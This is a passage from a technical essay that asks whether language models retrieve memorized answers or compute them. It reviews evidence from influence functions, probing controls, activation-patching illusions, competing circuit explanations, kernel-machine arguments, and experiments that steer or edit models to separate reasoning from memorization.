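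The test did not include EK-FAC. It also assumes that the most similar examples have the most influence, which favours methods that look for similarity. One of the paper's explanations for the failures is that harmful and harmless examples moved the weights equally far, although only the harmful ones changed the model's behaviour much. But the influence formula also accounts for the direction in which the weights move, and moves of the same length in different directions can have very different effects.

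Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested EK-FAC. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about invented functions, each of which always returns one made-up value, so they knew which documents contained each fact. When each function had one document, EK-FAC ranked the right one first about 70% of the time. When each had 50, only about 45% of those documents ranked in the top 50. Searching for shared words worked better because the functions' names were distinctive.

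Part of the problem is that tokens the model already predicts confidently produce almost no gradient. If the model gives a token probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

Each token's contribution is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99 contributes a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5, all else being equal. Leaving out this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document greatly improved the results.

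The same problem could affect the arithmetic results of Ruis and colleagues. A trained model assigns nearly all its probability to 3 after "7 − 4 =", so a document containing that sum would receive a low influence score for it, even if the model first learned the sum from that document. Many other documents probably contain the same sum, and each would add very little. The absence of arithmetic answers from the top 500 documents is therefore weaker evidence against answer retrieval than it appears. This objection applies less to the positive findings that documents showing a method rank highly and influence the answers to many questions.

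### Grammar learned from indirect evidence

Retraining is the best way to check influence scores, and it is practical with small models. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models on 15 grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical. For example, a model should give "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "herself".

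For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by influence and applied hand-written rules to exclude those that directly show the phenomenon. They called the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences the indirect evidence for that phenomenon. After removing these sentences, they retrained each model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order.

Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. The losses were also specific, because removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

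This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find groups of sentences that matter, at least in small models. It also shows that a model's grasp of a grammatical pattern depends partly on sentences that don't contain it. Answer retrieval doesn't predict this, and template retrieval doesn't obviously predict it either. But the indirect evidence often shared part of the relevant structure, so a supporter of template retrieval could say that the model assembles its templates from pieces. For some phenomena, including the passive, the rules excluded only sentences that used the test's own words. The indirect evidence for these phenomena could include the same construction with other words, and template retrieval predicts that such sentences would matter.

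### Arithmetic in an order the model never saw

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, came closer to testing a task that no training document demonstrates. They trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and multiplication followed by addition, but not addition followed by multiplication. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems that required adding and then multiplying, such as taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3 to get 156.

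The researchers used MAGIC, which scores a document's influence by following its effect through every training step instead of relying only on the finished model. To check the scores, they removed groups of training blocks, retrained, and compared the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. Over a full run of the smaller model, 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Even after the scores were limited in size, their rank correlation with the retraining results was only about 0.2, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. Scores calculated over a long run can therefore look plausible but be poor guides to which data the model needed.

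Even the accurate rankings applied to only one training run. When the researchers changed the random seed or the optimizer, the new rankings of the same blocks had almost no correlation with the old ones. The kinds of data with the largest effects stayed the same. This supports reading Ruis and colleagues' results as evidence about types of document, such as code or worked solutions, rather than about any particular document.

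The arithmetic data consisted of worked examples, isolated sums, descriptions in words, and code. The researchers took a checkpoint of the larger model that solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued training it, each time leaving out either one of these forms or an equal number of random blocks.

| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
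| Isolated sums | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The zero may mean that the model needs demonstrations of a procedure. But only the worked examples have the same format as the test, so without them the model may have been able to do the arithmetic but not to write it in the required format. Testing the model in several formats could distinguish these explanations.

Removing code made little difference, although Ruis and colleagues found code influential. Code might help by preparing a model to learn arithmetic. When the smaller model first trained on code without any arithmetic, it solved 130 of the 200 problems after a short period of arithmetic training, compared with 26 when it first trained on web text.

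The model's success on the missing order rules out a template that stores the two operations in a fixed sequence, but not a more flexible one. Because the model writes down the result of each step, it could have learned to apply whichever operation comes next to the last number it wrote.

### Tracing a circuit to its training data

Influence functions can also trace part of a network, instead of an answer, to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replaced f in the formula with a measure of how well an attention head works as an induction head, and used only the gradients for that head's weights. They applied this to Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, during the part of training when induction heads form.

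They then reran that part of training with altered data. Removing high-influence samples, up to 10% of the total, delayed the formation of induction heads or temporarily weakened them. Repeating high-influence samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random samples had little effect. Samples chosen for their influence on one induction head also affected the other induction heads, but affected other kinds of head much less.

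Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, tables of data and the meaningless string "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because copying what followed last time predicts such text well. The researchers also had a language model extract patterns from these samples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding the generated text strengthened the induction heads in all four model sizes, by about 10% to 16%.

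The models' ability to use context increased and decreased with the development of the heads. This adds to the evidence Chen and colleagues cite, which comes from removing heads after training, because the researchers changed how the heads developed. But repetitive text might also improve the use of context in other ways, and they accept that a hidden common cause remains possible.

No particular set of samples was essential. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential samples, and they kept developing when the researchers blocked learning from a random 95% of the samples in the window. Influential samples seem to speed up learning that would happen anyway with ordinary text. This makes it hard to identify a document from which the model could be retrieving the copying procedure, since almost any repetitive text helps the model learn it.

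## How far circuit findings can be trusted and generalised

Most evidence about mechanisms comes from probes, patches and circuit diagrams. Critics object that these methods can partly create the mechanisms they seem to find, and that the clearest results come from convenient cases.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers train a probe on correct answers, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model that isn't a transformer. They also gave every word a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed at this control task only by memorizing which tag belongs to which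 word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units also memorized nearly all the random tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

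Selectivity has problems of its own. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks are unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe looked the least selective of those compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. A low selectivity score may only mean that the probe can easily recover the word's identity, which the activations do contain.

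A control works best when it targets the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state would succeed. Patches using states from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 real probes in the main results beat their controls. Leaving out whole countries served a similar purpose in tests of the map in Llama-2.

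### Patches that open an unused path

A patch that changes the output seems to avoid this problem. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can work through a path the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden values:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

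Only h₃ carries the signal from the input to the output. h₁ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from a run where it is 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5. Patching the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally does too, although neither h₁ nor h₂ contributes to the output in a normal run. Their sum is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so the patch adds 2 to each, changing (h₁, h₂, h₃) from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

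Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. For a sentence like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that pass on which name came first, but no significant contribution from an MLP layer between them. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that layer and another in the residual stream, so that patching either would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed.

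| Location | Everything there | Trained direction | Trained direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but patching one direction inside the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same kind of removal, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses it.

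Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃ in the small network. When they removed the disconnected part of its direction, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so even the genuine direction fails by this standard. But they did not rescale the remaining part to full length. With rescaling, the genuine and misleading directions both give 5, so the test can't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden values swaps the two directions' roles.

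The GPT-2 result matters more. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size is still important because three such components together would change the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing every trained patch with a patch of the whole state, which involves no training. If a state consists of perpendicular parts, their effects approximately add up:

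effect of one part + effect of the rest ≈ effect of the whole

By this rule, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer would push the preference back by about 55 percentage points. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without isolating the concept any better. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that training a direction to maximise its effect tends to select such parts. In one small Qwen model judging film reviews, a direction trained this way had three times the effect of the whole state just before the output. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the whole state's effect instead removed most of the excess.

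This criticism applies mainly to directions that researchers train to change the output. The edits to Othello-GPT's board are less vulnerable to it because their directions came from probes trained to read the board, not to change the network's moves.

### Several explanations of one network

The clock and pizza algorithms are different methods used by different networks. A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network. Consider a network that should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1 (a function called XOR). It has two hidden neurons:

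u = 3a + 2b

v = max(0, 4a + 5b − 4)

It outputs 1 if u − v is above 0.

| a | b | u | v | u − v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Two explanations fit every row, depending on where we set the thresholds. If we count u as "on" above 1 and v as "on" above 3, then u is on when at least one input is 1, v is on when both are, and the network computes "at least one but not both". If we set the thresholds at 2.5 and 0.5 instead, u is a copy of a, v is a copy of b, and the last step checks whether they differ.

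Patching can distinguish the two explanations here. Suppose we run the network on a = 0 and b = 0, but replace u with 2, its value in the second row. The "at least one but not both" explanation predicts an output of 1. The copying explanation predicts 0, because a value of 2 still counts as a = 0. The network outputs 1, so the copying explanation is wrong.

Patching doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and found 85 circuits that each computed it perfectly without the rest of the network. These circuits averaged about 536 interpretations each. The interpretations only had to fit the activations, as in the table above, so patching might have eliminated many of them. But when the researchers tested just two candidate algorithms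 by patching, they found 159 perfect ways to match the algorithms to the network, including at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of explanations that matched perfectly under patching rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. Language models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these networks, but nobody has shown this. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to explain why.

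They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which make the same predictions, and several explanations of a network could likewise be equally useful for predicting and controlling it. The need for uniqueness also depends on what researchers are asking. If every explanation of how a model solves 3x + 5 = 26 includes the intermediate value 21, that counts against answer retrieval, even if researchers disagree about which neurons hold the value. But uniqueness matters for deciding whether a language model adds by rotation or by lookup table.

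### Any algorithm in any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough nonlinear mapping can match any network to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Each activation then identifies its input, so the mapping can compute whatever value the algorithm would have at that step. For 3x + 5 = 26, the mapping could subtract 5 from 26 itself and output 21, even if the network never subtracts.

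In their experiments, such mappings reached 100% accuracy under patching on the task with Mary and John, even in untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. An untrained network is therefore a valuable control for any method meant to find mechanisms. Makelov and colleagues mention an earlier example from computer vision, where a popular method for highlighting the important pixels in an image gave similar results whether or not the network had been trained.

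Sutter and colleagues say that the problem doesn't arise if researchers allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. This restriction may miss real mechanisms, since some small recurrent networks store information nonlinearly. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that there is no known nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This evidence is weakened by the fact that researchers mostly search with linear methods. These methods can still find some curved representations, such as the number helix, which fits in nine linear dimensions.

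Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model trained. A mapping's simplicity may therefore be better evidence of a learned mechanism than its accuracy.

### Whether circuits recur in other models

Even a correct account of one network may not apply to others. Researchers have found the clearest algorithms in small networks trained on a single task, but they have only partial diagrams of how production models handle individual prompts.

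In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that components in two models can count as "the same circuit" if they do the same job, sit in similar layers, form at the same point in training, or connect to other components in the same way. He tested timing and position for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all sizes, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation in their development. Their positions varied much more, even between seeds of the same size, so a researcher can't expect to find them in the same place in another model. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, and all the models had the same training data.

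Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to detect whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They made variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit. A pair of models scores near 1 if one model's activations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants.

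They first tested the method on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted its numbers. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with Mary and John, models averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 across the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium and a different one shared by Pythia models of all sizes.

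Sun and Toneva conclude that, for this task, studying Pythia's 160-million-parameter model is enough to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter one. That would make large models much easier to study, but models in a family also share training data and design, which could explain why their activations are similar. The method also requires researchers to know which components belong to the circuit. The low score between families suggests that a circuit found in GPT-2 may not exist in a similar model from another developer.

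Individual features may be less stable than whole circuits. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features from activations.

There is less evidence about whether circuits recur across prompts. The heads Trott studied behaved consistently across ten stories. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding 6 and 9 worked both in sums and in a list of references, and the heads that add 1 in Gemma-2 also helped shift letters. But researchers chose these cases because they looked promising. Haiku showed signs of planning in only about half the poems Lindsey and colleagues examined.

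### Ranking the evidence

Information that a probe can read is the weakest kind of evidence, even with good controls, because the network may not use it. A causal effect is stronger evidence, especially when researchers predict the new answer in advance. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". The evidence is stronger still if the researchers didn't train the intervention to produce that answer, and if the intervention has no larger effect than patching the whole state.

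The best evidence for a circuit finding is a full account of the mechanism that predicts the network's errors on new inputs. Right answers can't show which method of addition a network uses, because all correct methods give the same ones, but different methods tend to fail on different inputs. The pizza formula predicted which sums a network with only one circle would get wrong. Von Oswald and colleagues' single attention layer failed on unusually large inputs in the same way as gradient descent. Barez and colleagues describe calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable claims, and predicting errors is a demanding way to do so.

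| Finding | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Map of the world in Llama-2 | Readable information, with causal effects for a few neurons |
| "Texas" as a middle step in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Causal effect on a selected prompt, with the new answer predicted |
| Ordinary addition in language models | Causal effects, and partial explanations of errors |
| Board in Othello-GPT | Causal effects across many positions, with the new legal moves predicted |
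| Modular addition in small networks | Nearly full account, with errors predicted in some networks |

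## Whether a mechanism learned from examples is still retrieval

A supporter of the retrieval view can accept every mechanism found so far, including trigonometric addition, and still call it retrieval. Training starts from random weights and changes them in response to examples. On this argument, any procedure a network learns is a summary of its examples, and running the procedure is an indirect way of looking them up. Further discoveries about circuits could not refute this, because the argument is about where the weights came from rather than what they do.

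### Reasoning compiled into memory

Kambhampati makes a version of this argument about fine-tuning a language model on planning problems and their solutions. His group's limited attempts produced no significant improvement, though he allows that more data might lead to better plans. Even then, he says, fine-tuning would only turn planning into "memory-based approximate retrieval". He compares this to compiling System 2 into System 1, psychologist Daniel Kahneman's terms for slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking.

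He illustrates the problem with a well-known interview question, why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to think. Later ones could practise on lists of interview questions, so a good answer now mostly shows that they prepared. An interviewer who hears only the answer can't tell whether the candidate worked it out or remembered it, but one who could see how the candidate reached it might be able to.

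Kambhampati also sets a stricter condition, that finding a shortcut counts as reasoning only if the solver can establish from first principles that the shortcut is correct. A pocket calculator fails this condition because it can't prove that its method of multiplication works, yet it computes its products rather than looking them up. A network could therefore also fail the condition without retrieving anything.

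### Neural networks as kernel machines

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos gave the argument a mathematical form. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that deep networks are approximately equivalent to a method that memorizes its training data and compares each new input with it:

f(x) = Σ aₙ K(x, xₙ) + b

Here x is the new input, xₙ is the nth training example, aₙ is that example's weight, and b is a constant. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. In a common version, K shrinks as the distance between the inputs grows, so the nearest examples largely determine the prediction. If networks work like this, the training method alone makes them do something close to interpolating between examples, whatever circuits researchers find.

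The proof follows one output through training. Training on xₙ moves the weights along the gradient of the network's output for xₙ. The effect on the output for x depends on how well the two gradients line up:

K_t(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x, θ_t) · ∇f(xₙ, θ_t)

Here θ_t stands for the weights at time t. Adding up the effects over the whole of training, from time 0 to T, gives

f(x, θ_T) = f(x, θ₀) − (1/N) Σ ∫ ℓ′ₙ(t) K_t(x, xₙ) dt

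N is the number of examples, and ℓ′ₙ(t) measures how the loss on example n would change if the network's output for it rose slightly. With squared error, ℓ′ₙ(t) is proportional to the network's current error on that example. An example therefore contributes most if the network's error on it was large during training and the example's gradient resembles the gradient for x. The integral of K_t over training is the path kernel.

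The formula assumes infinitely small training steps, all examples at every step, and a smooth network. *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022) derives a version for steps of finite size, with an error that depends on the squares of the step sizes. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to training on random batches, including with the widely used optimizer Adam. The argument therefore doesn't depend much on idealised training, but there are better objections to the conclusion Domingos draws from it.

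One objection is that an ordinary kernel machine gives a training example the same weight for every new input, while Domingos's formula fits that form only if the weight, aₙ, is an average that changes with the new input x. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence difficult to interpret. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* treats it as a failure to meet the definition of a kernel machine, and at least partly answers the objection by deriving an exact kernel machine for classification networks that give every input the same output before training.

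The kernel's dependence on the training path is harder to answer. In most kernel methods, a person picks the measure of similarity before training. Here the measure comes out of training, and calculating it requires running the network on both inputs at every stage of training. Guo and colleagues point out that a real network's kernel changes during training and comes to depend on the data, and that the best networks outperform fixed-kernel versions by a wide margin. In a network that has learned modular addition, the gradients for 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 might align because the network computes the same sum for both. Explaining the network's answers by "similarity to stored examples" would then presuppose the addition it was meant to explain.

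The formula applies to a model that has learned an exact rule as well as to one that blends nearby training examples, so it rules out neither. Suppose f(x) = wx, where the weight w starts at 0 and training on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) raises it to 2. For an input of 1,000, the model outputs 2,000, and the formula attributes 400 of this to the pair (1, 2) and 1,600 to the pair (2, 4). This attribution is correct, but the finished model contains only the number 2 and doubles any input.

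The finished network also does not contain the path its weights took during training. Sun and Toneva programmed transformers directly to sort lists. If training produced a network with the same weights, it would process every list the same way, but only the trained network would have a path kernel. The formula therefore describes how training led to the network's outputs, much as influence functions do, rather than the steps the network takes to compute them.

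Domingos's argument still has some value as a warning about unfamiliar inputs. Courtois and colleagues found that networks solved simple tasks perfectly, even outside their training data. But a network trained to identify which parts of a flat shape are connected failed on shapes too different from those it had trained on. The theorem covers both the successes and the failures, so we can't use it to predict which to expect from a language model.

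### Where a procedure comes from and how it works

Grokking shows that learning from examples doesn't determine what kind of process a network runs. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on the same sums throughout, and it first memorized the answers, then learned an algorithm for computing them. Calling both retrieval because both came from examples leaves out the change from memorizing to computing, which is what needs explaining.

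The argument from origin also implies that much human calculation is retrieval. A child who divides 952 by 7 has learned the method from a teacher. The child recalls the steps, and facts such as 3 × 7 = 21, but has to work out the answer, 136. Chollet accepts this implication, since he counts solving ax + b = c by a school method as memorization. His position is consistent, but it means that "retrieval" no longer distinguishes language models from people. The child's calculation is arguably closer to retrieval than that of Nanda and colleagues' network, because the teacher demonstrated the method to the child, whereas the network was never shown the cosines it uses.

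If every learned mechanism counts as retrieval, no observation could count against the retrieval view, because every mechanism in a trained network is learned. Kambhampati's experiments did allow for such an observation. If GPT-4 had kept its score when he disguised the names in Blocksworld, that would have been evidence against retrieval. But his remark about fine-tuning is untestable in this way, because he classifies any improvement as retrieval before anyone has examined how the improved model finds its plans.

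### Applying a program or making a new one

Chollet offers the deflationist a better answer. He distinguishes applying a program one already has from synthesising a new one out of known parts. Someone who knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide, and works out unaided how to solve ax + b = c, has synthesised a new program. In 2024 Chollet held that language models can't do this on their own. His claim is about what a trained model does with an unfamiliar problem, so it doesn't depend on where the weights came from, and experiments could refute it.

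On this version of the retrieval view, a model can carry out a real algorithm, with intermediate steps and correct answers on new inputs, but it cannot devise the algorithm while working on the problem. This is consistent with the modular-addition network and with the finding by Ruis and colleagues that training documents that show a method influence how a model does mathematics.

It is harder to say what counts as retrieval in a language model, because the model can combine familiar operations in response to a prompt, as Gemma-2 did when given sums that were one too high. Supporters of this version of the template-retrieval view have to say beforehand which combinations would count as new, or the view can't be tested.

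### Unseen inputs, compression and internal edits

If retrieval is a claim about how a network works, results should be able to support or contradict it. The experiments suggest four tests: how well a mechanism handles unseen inputs, how much it compresses the data, how it responds to internal edits, and whether recall and computation depend on separable parts of the model.

The modular-addition network correctly answers nearly all of the about 8,900 sums missing from its training data. Llama 3 and GPT-4o did no better than chance when they had to combine two invented facts learned separately, so whatever lets them chain familiar facts works on a much narrower range of inputs. But wide coverage alone doesn't show that a system has a method, because Ned Block's lookup-table machine would respond well to everything in its table without having one.

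Unlike Block's machine, a real language model has to compress. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of just 20 tokens, far more than any computer could store replies to. The amount of compression is unusually clear in the case of modular addition. The full table has 12,769 entries, each one of 113 numbers, and takes about 87,000 bits to store. Specifying which five of 56 frequencies the model uses takes about 22 bits, although a complete description would also need the trigonometric rule and the strength of each frequency.

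Counting weights would give the opposite result, because the network's MLP layer alone has 131,072 of them, ten times the number of entries in the table. A fair measure counts only the information in the weights that affects the answers. Beckmann and Queloz report that, on measures of this kind, a network's complexity typically falls during grokking.

Editing a model's internal values shows whether it uses intermediate steps to produce its answers. Changing one entry in a lookup table changes one answer, but if a model computes with an intermediate value, changing that value should change every answer that depends on it, in the way the procedure requires. This happened when researchers replaced the representation of France with that of China inside a Claude model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a similar standard from recent philosophy, by which a feature represents something only if the model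 uses it in a way that explains the model's success.

All three tests can count against answer retrieval, and the compression and edit tests also count against interpolation between examples. All three are much less useful against template retrieval, because a stored procedure could pass them too.

### A direction for reasoning

The remaining test is whether recalling something and working it out use different parts of a model. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for such a difference in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from another:

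r = average h(reasoning questions) − average h(memory questions)

The reasoning questions included school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the memory questions included factual trivia. For MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, GPT-4o rated each question from 0 to 1 on how much reasoning it needed, and the researchers divided the questions at 0.5.

The resulting direction separated the two groups across subjects and languages. In Llama 3 8B, questions' positions along this direction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings. Programming tasks, which seem to need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

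Hong and colleagues then added a multiple of r to the residual stream on reasoning questions and subtracted a multiple of r on memory questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro and from 37.5% to 50.1% on the memory part. Most other gains were far smaller. On GSM8K, for example, Gemma 2 improved only from 61.9% to 63.5%.

Another experiment, which bears more directly on memorization, used GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with details such as the numbers changed. Suppressing the reasoning direction hurt the models more on the altered problems than on the originals, and mild suppression slightly improved their results on the originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen GSM8K in training and partly relied on memory for it. We would expect this pattern if a model can reach answers through either memory or reasoning.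 Anyone who holds that the model only retrieves would have to explain why suppression affected the two sets so differently.

The direction may still reflect the type of question more than how the model answers it. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on 400 reasoning and trivia questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two types with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 96%. The direction also changed after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.453 (1 would mean no change), although the new one separated the questions just as well.

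Vocabulary is a less convincing explanation for Hong and colleagues' results, because their direction worked in several languages and steering with it affected accuracy. But steering might only switch the model between recalling a stored fact and applying a stored method, which would be compatible with template retrieval.

When asked how fast a sound wave travels after its frequency quadruples, Llama 3 reasoned that it would travel at a quarter of the original speed. When the researchers steered it towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed doesn't change. The question was one of 184 that the model had got wrong and that lay on the unexpected side of the boundary. Steering raised accuracy on these questions from zero to 21%, but any disturbance that changed the model's answers would have made some of them right.

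### Removing the weights for memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked in a model's weights for the difference between memorization and reasoning. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a particular direction. Earlier research had found that a memorized example has high curvature, because a small change in the weights can destroy the memory.

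Averaging over many texts reverses this pattern. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. Their averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions used for only one memorized text therefore look flatter on average than directions that many texts share.

The researchers split each weight matrix W into simple components:

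W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢ vⱼᵀ

average curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ μⱼ

Each component reads the layer's input along the direction vⱼ and writes to its output along uᵢ, with strength Cᵢⱼ. μⱼ measures how strongly ordinary text activates vⱼ, and λᵢ measures how strongly the loss depends on uᵢ. In three late MLP layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. The table shows how much of its original performance the model retained.

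| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The model could no longer recite most of the passages it had memorized, but its logical reasoning was almost intact. This is strong evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different weights, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everything a model does is a form of recitation.

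The edit impaired arithmetic more than factual recall. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but it gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

Arithmetic depends on the same kind of weights as memorized text, which is consistent with the retrieval view but doesn't establish it. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorized the sums, or that it may use narrow, specialized directions to calculate precisely. They add in their limitations section that these directions could be part of a sophisticated structure such as the number helix. Average curvature can't distinguish between these possibilities because it reflects how widely a direction matters across texts, so even an exact algorithm for addition would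 look flat if few texts used it.

The results for facts suggest the same conclusion. The edit hardly affected accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the chief executives of companies by 78%. The model has to recall both kinds, so the method seems to separate widely used machinery from rarely used machinery, which only partly matches the distinction between computing and remembering. Claude 3.5 Haiku's lookup table for 6 and 9 would probably count as rarely used, even though it is part of a calculation.

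### Placing a bag of heuristics

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain a hierarchy of mechanisms. Verbatim fragments, n-gram statistics and heuristics based on shallow correlations are at the lower end. Features that unify many descriptions of one thing come next, followed by internal representations of facts and changing situations. Compact circuits that capture a principle behind many facts are at the top. The higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones, so Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanisms handle a given task rather than where language models as a class belong in the hierarchy. Haiku used both a shortcut and a two-step route from Dallas to Austin, so mechanisms at two levels would have contributed to a single answer.

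A bag of heuristics is hard to place in this hierarchy. The table compares the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic with simpler and more compact mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Unseen inputs | Compression | Internal edits | Recall and computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table | No method for them | None | One entry, one answer | Recall only |
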